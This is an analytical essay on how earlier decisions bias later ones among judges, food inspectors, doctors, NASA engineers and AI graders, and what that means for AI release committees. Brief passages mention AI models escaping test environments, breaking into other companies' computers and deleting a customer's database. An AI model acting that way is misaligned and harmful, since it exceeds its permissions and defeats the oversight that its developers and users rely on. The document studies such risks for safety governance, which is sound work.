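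Chen and colleagues consider the gambler's fallacy the most likely explanation. Judges and umpires reacted most strongly to their latest approval, whereas only the number of recent approvals should matter if they were filling a self-imposed quota. Umpires also alternated more after correct calls than after mistakes, which suggests they weren't trying to make up for bad calls.

Contrast is harder to rule out. Under the gambler's fallacy, a judge expects a weaker case before seeing it, while contrast arises only once the judge has seen both cases. A record of decisions doesn't show which occurred. If contrast were responsible, an outstanding application should hurt the next applicant more than a barely successful application would. Chen and colleagues found no reliable sign of this among judges or loan officers, but their measures of quality were imperfect, and umpires were slightly more likely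 to call the next pitch a ball after an obvious strike, as contrast predicts.

### Food-safety inspectors

Food-safety inspectors shift in the opposite direction. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, predicted that visiting a badly run kitchen would affect an inspector's emotions and opinion of local kitchens in general, leading the inspector to report more violations at the next one. In the published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, they report that this happened.

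The *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* reports that, across 12,017 inspections, each extra violation at one establishment was associated with about 1.7% more violations at the next one the inspector visited. Ten extra violations at the previous establishment would add about 18%, or roughly 0.4 of a violation, given the average of 2.4 per visit. The analysis compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, so strict inspectors or neighbourhoods with dirty kitchens do not alone explain the result.

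Inspectors cited about 8% more violations after visiting a place that had clearly deteriorated, but the number they cited did not detectably change after visiting one that had clearly improved. The effect was nearly as strong for the first visit of the day, even though at least a night had passed since the previous inspection, and the inspection two visits back had a weaker effect.

An inspector who has already seen hundreds of kitchens should learn very little about the next one from the last, so this effect is hard to defend as learning. The stricter reports may still be more accurate. Ibanez and Toffel assume that the additional violations were real and that inspectors overlook such violations at other times. They estimate that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the effect of the previous place were twice as strong and if tiredness and wanting to finish on time had no effect.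 A distortion can therefore make a verdict more accurate when the usual standard is too loose.

The type of work may explain why inspectors and asylum judges shift in opposite directions. Inspectors search for violations, and after a bad kitchen they mostly found them faster rather than staying longer. Judges hear evidence that others have gathered. Red teams search for faults as inspectors do, while release committees, like judges, rule on what they are given. A dangerous system might therefore make a red team stricter with the next one and a committee more lenient. But this is only a guess from two studies that also differ in many other ways.

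### When threats become rare

How people redefine a category depends on how common its cases have been over a longer period. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students a series of 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. After the first 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some of the students, who began to call dots blue that they would have rejected earlier.

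The effect appeared even when Levari and colleagues told participants that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to be consistent, paid them for consistency, or made the change sudden. When blue dots became more common instead, participants narrowed their idea of blue.

The same thing happened with more complex judgments. As threatening faces became rare, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening. In the experiment closest to a release committee's work, participants played members of an ethics board and ruled on 240 proposals for scientific studies. As unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

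If AI evaluators behaved this way, they would become stricter once the most glaring faults had disappeared, and start to flag behaviour they used to pass. During a wave of serious incidents, milder misconduct would start to look acceptable to them.

But the direction of the shift depends on whether people find out if they were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, participants again widened their idea of blue. With feedback after every answer, they narrowed it and missed more of the blue dots. In both conditions, their criterion for calling a dot blue moved while their sensitivity stayed largely the same.

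Lyu and colleagues suggest that people rely on different cues depending on whether they get feedback. Take the earlier example of a committee that stops every system with a danger score above 1. If the share of dangerous systems falls from 50% to 10%, the committee will stop 23% of systems instead of 50%. Without feedback, its members may think they have become too lenient and start stopping systems at lower scores. With feedback, they would notice that nine in ten of their mistakes are now unnecessary stops, and would raise the score needed to stop a system.

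Loosening is the right response here if letting a dangerous system through is as bad as stopping a safe one. The line that produces the fewest mistakes moves from 1 to about 2.1, but a committee using that line would let through more than half of the dangerous systems. If letting a dangerous system through is nine times as bad, the line should stay at 1. Feedback on accuracy alone can therefore lead a committee to make fewer mistakes but cause more harm.

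Release committees also get one-sided feedback. If they release a dangerous system, it may cause an incident, but if they hold back a safe one, nobody finds out how it would have behaved. Lyu and colleagues gave feedback on every answer, so it is unclear which way a committee would shift. For experts such as radiologists, they suggest mixing cases with known answers into the normal workload and giving immediate feedback on those. For AI, this could mean occasionally sending a committee a file on a system already known to be dangerous. Lyu and colleagues note that the effects of such partial feedback are unknown.

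### Carry-over in AI graders

AI models often grade many items in one prompt so that the instructions don't have to be repeated for each item. Researchers can give a model the same items hundreds of times in different orders, which would be impractical with a human committee.

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to accept or reject 30 research proposals. Each model graded 200 batches, each containing all 30 proposals in shuffled order. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

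Part of this gap could have an innocent cause. Every batch contained each proposal once, so after a good proposal the remaining ones were slightly worse on average. With 30 proposals, however, this can account for at most 3.4 points of the 6.4-point gap. Li and Ding remove its influence by estimating the quality of each proposal separately. A simple version of their model is

P(accept) = σ(θ + βY + γF + u), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

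Here θ is the quality of the proposal, Y is 1 if the grader accepted the previous proposal and 0 otherwise, F is 1 for the first proposal in a batch and 0 otherwise, and u is the grader's leniency in that batch. β is the carry-over effect and was negative for all three models. If β were −0.3, a proposal with a 73% chance of acceptance after a rejection would have a 67% chance after an acceptance. A much stronger proposal's chance would fall only from 95% to 93%, so the effect is largest for borderline proposals. For Gemini, only the last verdict mattered, but for Claude, an acceptance in any of the last three verdicts lowered the chance of another.

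To rank proposals more reliably, Li and Ding recommend presenting them in a balanced set of orders called a Williams square. Each item appears equally often in every position and equally often directly after every other item. For four items, the orders could be ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. The grader's verdicts still alternate, but no item gains an advantage by following a weak one more often than its rivals do. Simple averages can still mislead when the aim is to measure how much better one group of items is than another, however many batches one runs. For that purpose, Li and Ding recommend fitting the full model.

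Earlier scores can also pull an AI grader's ratings towards them. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) builds on a well-known experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number unrelated to the question, then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. Those who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25%, while those who saw 65 estimated 45%.

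Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt called the text a revision and included a score from an earlier attempt. The researchers had drawn that score at random, always below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings in this condition. Ratings fell by 0.7 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.4 for GPT-4.1, but by less than 0.1 for two others. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

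The models did not know that the earlier scores were random, so a grader that took them for real assessments had some reason to lower its rating. The result therefore shows a lack of independence more clearly than irrationality. In a closer look at a few models and tasks, adding a failing score changed the ratings a great deal, but changing it to a different failing score made little further difference. Every earlier score was a fail, so the experiment does not show whether a high score would make a grader more lenient.

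Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried telling the grader to disregard the earlier information and asking it to reason step by step. Neither reduced the total effect on ratings, although they tested this on only one combination of model and task. In a separate experiment on a company's own data, the warning to disregard earlier information did improve accuracy. The more direct remedy is to leave the earlier score out of the prompt until the grader has given its own.

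Other items in a prompt can change a verdict even when the prompt contains no earlier scores. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, sorted the same 2,000 items into different random batches of 25 and had five small open-weight models grade them. When the models judged harmful comments and graded short answers, a new batch changed 11–22% of their verdicts, at least 6.5 percentage points more than trivial changes such as rewording the instructions did. Somewhat larger models changed 6–15% of their verdicts. The five small models changed only 3–4% of their star ratings for reviews, an easier task.

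Overall accuracy hardly showed the problem, because some items moved up while others moved down. Small influences can also flip many verdicts near a pass mark. In Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, with the pass mark in the middle of the underlying scores, moving items to a new batch flips 4.5% of verdicts if the batch accounts for 1% of the variation in those scores, and 14.4% if it accounts for 10%.

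To find the cause, Xie and Alanwar edited prompts partway through grading. Replacing the model's own earlier verdicts changed later ones, and so did replacing the texts of the other items. Taking a majority vote across nine shuffled orders of a batch still left more than half of the changed verdicts, partly because each item shared its batch with the same other items. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one at a time. A company can recover most of the extra cost by storing the shared instructions so the model doesn't reprocess them for every item.

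### From a grading session to a release committee

All of these effects come from long series of fairly ordinary decisions, often made within a single session. They do not prove that a committee's decision on one release affects its decision on the next. Release committees discuss long reports as a group, and weeks or months may pass between major decisions. Among asylum judges, carry-over was about half as large when the previous case was on an earlier day. The food-safety inspectors' reactions persisted overnight, but nobody checked whether they lasted for months.

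Anchoring may be the effect most likely to survive a long gap between verdicts, because it can work through documents as well as memory. If a new model's file includes its predecessor's risk rating, the committee sees that rating no matter how long ago it was set. Yet the rating may also be useful evidence, since successive models from one company often share training methods and safeguards. The experiments avoided this problem by using random scores or random orders. But a company releases its models in only one order, and similar verdicts on two models may simply reflect similarities between the models.

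The loan officers and AI graders also saw no outcomes between one verdict and the next. But a release committee may learn that a model it approved has broken into another company's computers, or that months have passed without trouble. It can then react to that outcome as well as to its own last decision, like a doctor whose patient has suffered a complication.

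## When success loosens standards

Serious incidents are rare compared with the number of tests and releases, so when a release committee approves a risky step, usually nothing goes wrong. A clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters, but people may treat it as strong evidence, and over time an organisation may raise the level of risk it considers acceptable. Experiments give fairly good support for the claim that individuals read too much into a clean record. The evidence that organisations come to accept more risk is mainly from the space shuttle programme, and it is much less clear whether this is happening at AI laboratories.

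### Learning the odds from experience

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared two ways of learning about a risk. In the study, 100 students in Israel chose between pairs of gambles. Half read a description of each gamble, including the odds. The other half saw two unmarked buttons and could click them as often as they liked, drawing one outcome per click, before choosing which gamble to play for money.

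One of the pairs resembles a release decision, where a developer weighs the certain loss from a delay against a small chance of a large loss. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among students who had read the odds, 36% gambled, compared with 72% of those who had learned by clicking.

The students who clicked typically stopped after about 15 draws, and in small samples a rare outcome usually turns up less often than its odds imply. Across all the gambles, 78% of these students saw the rare outcome less often than expected. In the pair above, all 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than expected chose to gamble, while only 6 of the other 13 did.

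Companies would have the same problem. Suppose 100 companies each release ten models, and each release has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident. About 82 companies will have no incidents, and the other 18 will have at least one incident in their ten releases. The average rate across all 100 will be about 2%, but most companies' records will make their releases look safer than they are.

The students may therefore have judged their evidence well but had misleading evidence. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the same data using the frequencies each student had seen instead of the true odds. Most choices then fitted prospect theory, a model in which people give small probabilities too much weight. Fox and Hadar also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the odds. The estimates closely followed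 the observed frequencies, and Fox and Hadar concluded that sampling error explained almost the whole effect.

Later work suggests that sampling error is the largest cause, but not the only one, of people underweighting rare events when they learn from experience. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) removed sampling error by having students draw all 100 balls from each of two boxes, and most students kept a tally. The students then chose between a small chance of a large prize and a large chance of a smaller one, with the two options set to be about equally attractive to each student. Only 38% chose the small chance of the large prize, compared with 56% of students who had read a description. In a second experiment, people overestimated the chance of the rare event when asked about it but still chose as if it hardly mattered.

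*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. When people could decide for themselves when to stop sampling, 36% of the time they chose without having seen every possible outcome. But even when the frequencies they saw came within 10% of the true odds, a gap between choices based on experience and choices based on described odds remained in five of the six problems with enough data. By the simpler of two measures, the gap was about 20 percentage points when one option was certain, and it almost disappeared when both were risky. A committee that regards delay as a small but certain loss faces the kind of choice in which the gap is large.

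These students differ from a release committee in two ways. The students had no reason to suspect a large loss until they drew one, whereas a committee knows that disasters are possible however clean its record. A committee also receives written risk estimates, so it learns from description as well as experience. This knowledge may not protect it for long. Barron and Ursino cite two earlier experiments in which people who knew the odds from the start still came to underweight rare events over repeated choices, although neither experiment corrected for luck in the outcomes people saw.

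### Near misses that look like successes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, found that a near miss often makes a committee less careful. This happens even though the committee has watched the danger begin, and so has more evidence of it than a clean record would give.

In one study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure partly by chance. The lucky manager got about the same ratings as the successful one, and the manager of the failed mission got lower ratings than both. This is an example of outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew when making it. If only luck separated the lucky manager from the one who failed, the two deserved the same rating. An organisation that questions only the manager who failed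 misses the chance to learn from the lucky manager's decisions.

In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave participants data on how often a failure occurred. One group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, and that group was more willing to take the riskier option.

Their choice could have been sensible, because a near miss can justify a lower estimate of risk if it reveals that a safeguard works, as in the example of the caught escape. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants were updating their estimates in this way, but their analysis suggests that participants felt safer without necessarily believing that failure had become less likely. If that is right, the near miss distorted participants' judgment by loosening their criterion without changing their estimate of the danger. The same distortion in a release committee would be hard to detect from its reports,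 because the estimated risk could stay constant while the members became more willing to accept it.

The effect also appears outside project management, and expertise does not seem to remove it. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011), both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after experiencing a near miss.

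But some near misses do make people more careful. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and took more risks, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to protect themselves. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. On PreventionWeb, the researchers call the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable", because one makes the system look strong and the other makes it look weak.

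For AI, this would make the wording of an incident log important. Suppose a model escapes its test environment but harms nobody, because a technician had disconnected the network that morning for an unrelated repair. Whoever writes the log could record that the model escaped and reached no outside system, or that it would have reached the internet on any other day. Both entries are true, but the first would probably leave readers more willing to repeat the test under the same conditions.

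None of these experiments involved AI evaluators. The alarming account of an incident is also not always accurate, so if monitoring caught the model, the log should record that.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was 31°F, just below freezing, and they feared the cold would stop the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints from working. The launch went ahead, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

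The O-rings had been getting damaged for years, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to explain why NASA kept flying. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* credits her 1996 book on the launch with popularising the term "normalization of deviance", in which people repeatedly breach a safety rule without bad results and come to treat the breach as normal. NASA's engineers recorded the damage openly and believed that the shuttle was safe, unlike a manager who knowingly trades safety for profit.

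In *System Effects*, a later chapter on NASA's two shuttle accidents, Vaughan explains how safe flights changed the way engineers interpreted damage to the shuttle. After a flight with a damaged seal, the next one often had less damage or none, so the engineers thought they had found and fixed the cause. When damage exceeded what they had decided to accept, the circumstances seemed so unusual that they did not expect them to recur. Once some damage had become frequent, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

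The first of these inferences was especially weak. Seven of the 23 earlier flights with booster-joint records had O-ring damage. Even if a repair did nothing, the next flight would have had roughly a 70% chance of coming back without such damage. Similarly, when an AI company changes a model after a failure and then sees a clean test, the clean test is weak evidence that the change worked unless the failure was frequent before.

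The joints also had a backup. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* explains that a second O-ring had kept hot gas from escaping each time the first was damaged, and that NASA waived its O-ring requirements so that shuttles could fly with slight erosion. These near misses showed that the first seal was unreliable and that the second had held so far. But cold affects both seals. On the eve of the launch, Thiokol itself noted that colder O-rings are harder and take longer to seat. Flights in warm weather could not reveal this shared weakness.

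In Vaughan's account, NASA always stopped flying to repair a problem that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. But many parts showed some anomaly on every mission, and the schedule left no time for a thorough study of ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Success therefore loosened the standard mainly for borderline cases, where the carry-over experiments also found the largest effects.

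NASA's reviews did not correct this. Before each launch, the engineering assessments went through a four-level review that was adversarial and open to all. Senior reviewers knew about the O-ring damage but relied on the project groups' analysis of how serious it was, and each approval rested partly on the previous ones. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy" because the organisation's structure hid the danger even though nobody was concealing it. The internal safety staff depended on NASA for funding and could not run their own tests, and an independent panel visited only occasionally.

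By January 1986 the successes had also reversed the burden of proof. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) says that NASA had once required proof that a flight was safe, but the engineers who wanted to delay *Challenger* had to prove that launching was unsafe. They could not, and Thiokol's final recommendation was to launch.

The same process led to a second accident. NASA reorganised its safety work after *Challenger*, but the new safety office never got the direct authority that a presidential commission had recommended. Safety offices at NASA's centres still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. In 2003 falling foam destroyed the shuttle *Columbia*. NASA had known about the foam problem for years, and each safe return had made it look more acceptable.

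### What the flight record could have shown

The engineers had useful data on the night before the Challenger launch, but they looked at only part of it. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley reanalysed the O-ring record in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). Cherry reprints their introduction in *'Challenger'*, a University of Waterloo teaching handout.

The chart discussed that night plotted O-ring damage against temperature for the seven damaged flights. The worst damage had occurred at 53°F, on the coldest launch so far, but the second-worst had occurred at 75°F. Thiokol told NASA that the temperature data were not conclusive. The chart left out the undamaged flights because the people who prepared it thought those flights contained no information about temperature. Including them changes the apparent relationship between temperature and damage.

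| Joint temperature at launch | Damaged flights | Undamaged flights |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 0 |
| 65°F or above | 3 | 16 |

The first column alone shows no clear pattern, but the two columns together show that every cold flight had damage and most warm ones did not. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones.

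Dalal and colleagues estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, compared with at least 2% if the launch had waited until 60°F. The 13% figure is uncertain because they had to extrapolate 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch. They also knew how the flight had ended, but hindsight is a weaker objection than usual here because the engineers were already arguing about temperature before the launch and had the numbers.

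The estimate also shows why the burden of proof mattered. If everyone at the meeting had accepted a 13% chance of disaster, nobody could have proved the launch unsafe, because it would probably have succeeded, but nobody could have proved it safe either. With evidence like this, a rule to launch unless someone proves danger and a rule to wait unless someone proves safety lead to opposite decisions.

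NASA's successful launches were real evidence of safety, but only for launches in warm weather. Even if conditions had never varied, 24 flights without a loss would have ruled out only loss rates above about 12%. A company's record of safe AI releases needs the same care. A committee needs to know about the uneventful releases as well as the incidents, including how capable the models were, what tools they had and who was trying to misuse them. Otherwise it can't tell where the clean record applies and where the next model would go beyond it, as NASA did by launching at 31°F.

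### Are AI laboratories drifting in the same way?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI laboratories face the same four conditions that preceded the *Challenger* disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, people take the absence of disaster as evidence of safety, information about dangers fails to reach those who could act on it, and outside oversight loses its independence. Under these conditions, a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards a disaster.

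The three cases were chosen because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which they did because the cases were disasters. This makes it hard to tell whether the four conditions cause accidents. Suppose that 90% of organisations running dangerous technology have all four conditions, and that the conditions make no difference. There would still be a 73% chance that three disasters picked at random all showed them. To tell whether the conditions matter, one would also need to know how often they occur in organisations that had no disaster.

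Barkett and colleagues accept part of this objection, saying their cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in all five industries it covered, including aviation, healthcare and rail. This suggests that the process is common. If so, most organisations that go through it probably avoid catastrophe, at least for a long time, and its presence in an AI company would be a weaker warning.

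The record also leaves out organisations that were right to relax a rule, because nobody appoints a commission to investigate a rule that was safely dropped. Some precautions are unnecessary, and dropping them leaves more time for the ones that matter. Even at NASA, most of the anomalies that engineers accepted never destroyed a shuttle. An observer in 1985 who objected to every accepted anomaly would have been right about the O-rings but wrong about many other parts.

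Barkett and colleagues also say that the four conditions appeared one at a time in the earlier disasters but appear together in AI. This does not fit Vaughan's account of NASA, which includes schedule pressure, false reassurance from safe flights, structural secrecy and weak safety oversight. AI companies may still be worse placed in other ways, since they are much younger than NASA or Boeing were and their systems are harder to inspect than a rubber seal.

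**Production pressure** is the easiest of the four conditions to accept, because a few companies are competing to release the most capable models and governments treat AI as a matter of national rivalry. But this pressure doesn't by itself show that standards have loosened. Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof in AI has already shifted to those who argue for caution, as it did at NASA. OpenAI's policies give this claim mixed support. The company treats a danger it cannot rule out as real, which puts the burden on those who want to release. But it also allows itself to relax its safeguards after a rival's release, so its own rules let competition lower the standard.

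**False assurance from success.** Barkett and colleagues argue that each generation of models released without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, even though the next is more capable. They recommend treating past releases as precedent rather than proof, and gathering new evidence of safety for each generation. They go too far in calling it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. It is evidence, and the mistake is giving it too much weight or applying it to a different system.

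It is harder to show that companies are making this mistake. Barkett and colleagues point to the Hugging Face break-in, but an escape can happen without standards gradually loosening beforehand. OpenAI's failure to act on earlier escapes is more relevant because it resembles NASA's response to the first damaged seals. However, OpenAI also cautioned against reading too much into Astra's clean test results, which is evidence against the claim.

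To show that safety information fails to reach leaders, Barkett and colleagues rely mainly on safety researchers who left AI companies and said publicly that products had taken priority over safety. These accounts matter, but they show a slightly different problem. If leaders heard a warning and went ahead, the information reached them and they gave it too little weight. People who leave in protest are also more likely to speak publicly than people who stay because they think the process works.

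The concern has some structural basis. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, like NASA's senior reviewers, works from other people's reports and may adopt their view of which problems are minor. The group can ask for further testing, unlike NASA's internal safety staff, but outsiders cannot tell how often it does.

Barkett and colleagues consider **weakened outside oversight** the most advanced of the four conditions, since AI companies write, apply and enforce most of their own safety policies. They add that the expertise needed to check a frontier model builds up inside the companies, so outsiders fall further behind each year. The American aviation regulator similarly let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX.

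But AI oversight started from very little and is growing, whereas "erosion" implies that it used to be stronger. The Californian and European rules and the embedded assessments at OpenAI are all recent. They may well be too weak, but that is a different problem from strict overseers becoming too friendly with developers. For example, the outside assessors depend on OpenAI for access, and Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who do not need a developer's cooperation.

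The idea is also harder to apply to AI because the field has few settled standards. NASA had an O-ring requirement, so we can tell when engineers departed from it. Barkett and colleagues reply that practices that would look deviant against a mature standard become the standard in AI. That could be true, but it leaves outsiders with no fixed point from which to measure drift. The best available substitute is probably a company's own earlier promises.

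Barkett and colleagues say they have no decisive evidence that drift is happening. They acknowledge that people in AI are far more aware of the danger than people at NASA or Boeing were, and that researchers' departures and revised safety policies could also mean that companies are learning under difficult conditions. To tell the two apart, they propose to study successive versions of the companies' policies. Changes that follow new information about safety would suggest learning, while changes that follow competitors' moves and make the wording more permissive over time would suggest drift.

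This test would be useful but difficult to carry out. When rival companies release models every few weeks, almost any policy revision will come soon after a competitor's release, whatever the reason for the revision. A rival's release can also be information about safety, since it may show that a dangerous ability is closer than people thought. And the loosening may not appear in written policies. NASA flew with damaged seals under a waiver, so anyone looking for drift at an AI company would also need to count the exceptions the company granted to its own rules.

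## When failure tightens standards

After a failure, people usually become more cautious about whatever failed. Studies of doctors show this most clearly, because researchers can use medical records to compare how the same doctor treated patients before and after one of them was harmed. The reaction often goes further than the evidence justifies, and it tends to wear off. The added caution does not always improve safety, since people may switch to an equally dangerous alternative. When a failure is very informative, people may react too little. Almost all of this evidence comes from outside AI.

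### Why one bad result counts for so much

Suppose a release committee approves an AI agent that then deletes a customer's database. The committee knew this could happen and had judged the risk small enough to accept. Several biases could now make the committee too strict with the next agent.

People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can recall examples, a tendency called the availability heuristic. A deleted database is easier to recall than a thousand uneventful sessions, so the committee may overestimate the chance of another deletion.

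Hindsight bias changes how the committee remembers the risk it accepted. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 1975 demonstration by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. People read about a situation, learned how it ended, and guessed what probability people who hadn't been told the ending would give it. Their guesses were higher than the probabilities such people actually gave. Committee members may similarly come to believe that anyone could have foreseen the deletion, and that their old standard was careless.

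Outcome bias can affect the committee even if it remembers the odds correctly. To isolate this effect, Baron and Hershey told 20 students the odds behind 15 medical decisions and asked them to rate each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man could have a heart operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision to operate 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all matched pairs of cases, decisions scored 0.7 points higher after a success.

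The death was no reason to think the decision had been wrong. The man could expect ten more years without the operation and nearly 14 on average with it, even if the higher life expectancy applied only to survivors. If a surgeon stopped operating after one death, each later patient in the same position would lose almost four years of life expectancy.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one outcome, so nobody could give both versions the same rating, as many of the students had. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was wider when the physician had made the decision than when the patient had. This may be relevant to committees, which also take risks on other people's behalf.

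The students Baron and Hershey asked said outcomes should not count, so they were breaking their own rule. In the replication, only 44 people said so, and they showed the bias too. Most participants thought outcomes should count, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. A committee may therefore see nothing to correct. Neither experiment included a group that learned no outcome, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from harsher judgments after failure and how much from more generous ones after success.

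Judging a decision by its result is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew. After an accident, a regulator who cannot see a company's internal reasoning has some reason to suspect it was poor. The committee that made the decision doesn't need this clue because it has the original file. A result can also improve estimates of the risk in similar future cases, but only to the extent that the risk was uncertain. For example, drawing a red card is informative about a deck's composition only if the composition wasn't already known.

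Outcome bias also seems to affect what experts do next. Aiyer and colleagues cite research in which basketball coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss, even when the loss was narrow and uninformative.

### Doctors after a patient comes to harm

Doctors prescribe warfarin to prevent blood clots in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes, but the drug can also cause serious bleeding. A doctor can therefore harm a patient by prescribing it or by withholding it.

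Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, used Ontario health records to study how doctors reacted to each kind of harm. They found 530 doctors who had a patient bleed severely while on warfarin and who saw other patients with atrial fibrillation in both the three months before the bleed and the three months after. The share of these other patients who received warfarin fell from 48.5% before the bleed to 41.9% afterwards. Among 704 doctors whose patient had a stroke while not on warfarin, the share barely changed, from 36.9% to 35.9%. The table gives the change in the odds of a warfarin prescription after adjusting for differences between patients.

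| Days since the event | After a bleed on warfarin | After a stroke without warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 21% lower | 5% lower |
| 91–180 | 40% lower | 5% higher |
| 181–270 | 39% lower | 22% higher |
| 271–360 | 28% lower | 23% higher |

A 40% drop in the odds means about 36 of every 100 patients received warfarin instead of 48. The drop was borderline statistically significant in the first 90 days and clearer after that, perhaps because some doctors did not hear about the bleed right away. The same doctors prescribed ACE inhibitors, another heart medicine, about as often as before, so they had not become wary of drugs in general.

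The difference between the two columns is less certain than it looks. None of the changes after a stroke was statistically reliable, but the study would probably have missed an increase much smaller than 30%, so doctors may have reacted to strokes too, but more weakly.

Choudhry and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is availability, since a major bleed is dramatic and easy to remember. The second is that doctors may regret harm from a treatment they gave more than harm from one they withheld. If release committees feel the same way, an accident with a released model will tighten their standard more than a harmful delay will loosen it.

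Learning could explain only a little of the drop. Suppose a doctor believes that 3% of patients on warfarin will bleed, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from 1,000 patients. One more bleed would raise the estimate to 3.1%, which doesn't justify withholding the drug from a quarter of the patients who would otherwise have received it, especially as about 92% of the patients in the study were at high risk of a stroke. A bleed might reveal that a particular doctor was setting doses badly, which clinical trials could not show, but the remedy would be better dosing.

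The health economist Manasvini Singh found a much smaller effect in a 2021 study of 86,345 deliveries by 231 physicians at two hospitals. UMass Amherst reports that after complications in a caesarean, physicians were 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points more likely to deliver their next patient's baby vaginally. After complications in a vaginal delivery, they were 0.1 to 1.1 points more likely to perform a caesarean next. The ranges cover different ways of analysing the data.

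These physicians avoided the method that had just gone wrong but did not become more cautious overall. An AI company could do the same with its safeguards. After human reviewers miss a dangerous request, it might switch to an automated monitor, then switch back when the monitor fails, without evidence either time that the replacement works better.

Li and Colby (2021), in *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, a commentary on Singh's study, consider whether switching could be a form of learning. They accept that it would make sense if consecutive patients were very similar, since a plan that failed for one might then fail for the next. But the order in which women arrive in labour gives no reason to expect this. The timing does not look like learning either, because a real lesson about caesareans should last longer than the effect did. Only the most recent delivery mattered,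 and its influence disappeared if the next delivery came more than 72 hours later.

Li and Colby also report that switching led to slightly worse results for mothers and babies, including a higher probability of death. More experienced physicians switched more often, whereas experienced asylum judges had shown less carry-over from one case to the next than their colleagues. So experience does not reliably prevent overreaction to the last case.

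It is unclear why doctors reacted to a bleed for most of a year but to a difficult birth for only a few days. Obstetricians soon perform another delivery, which may replace the last one in memory, while few doctors see a second major bleed soon after the first. Serious AI incidents are also rare for any one committee, so the warfarin study may be the better guide, but this is a guess.

### How avoiding an option preserves a mistake

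A doctor who stops prescribing warfarin also stops seeing patients do well on it. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on one again, even a cold one. People who overrate an option keep using it and discover their error, while people who underrate it avoid it and never find out.

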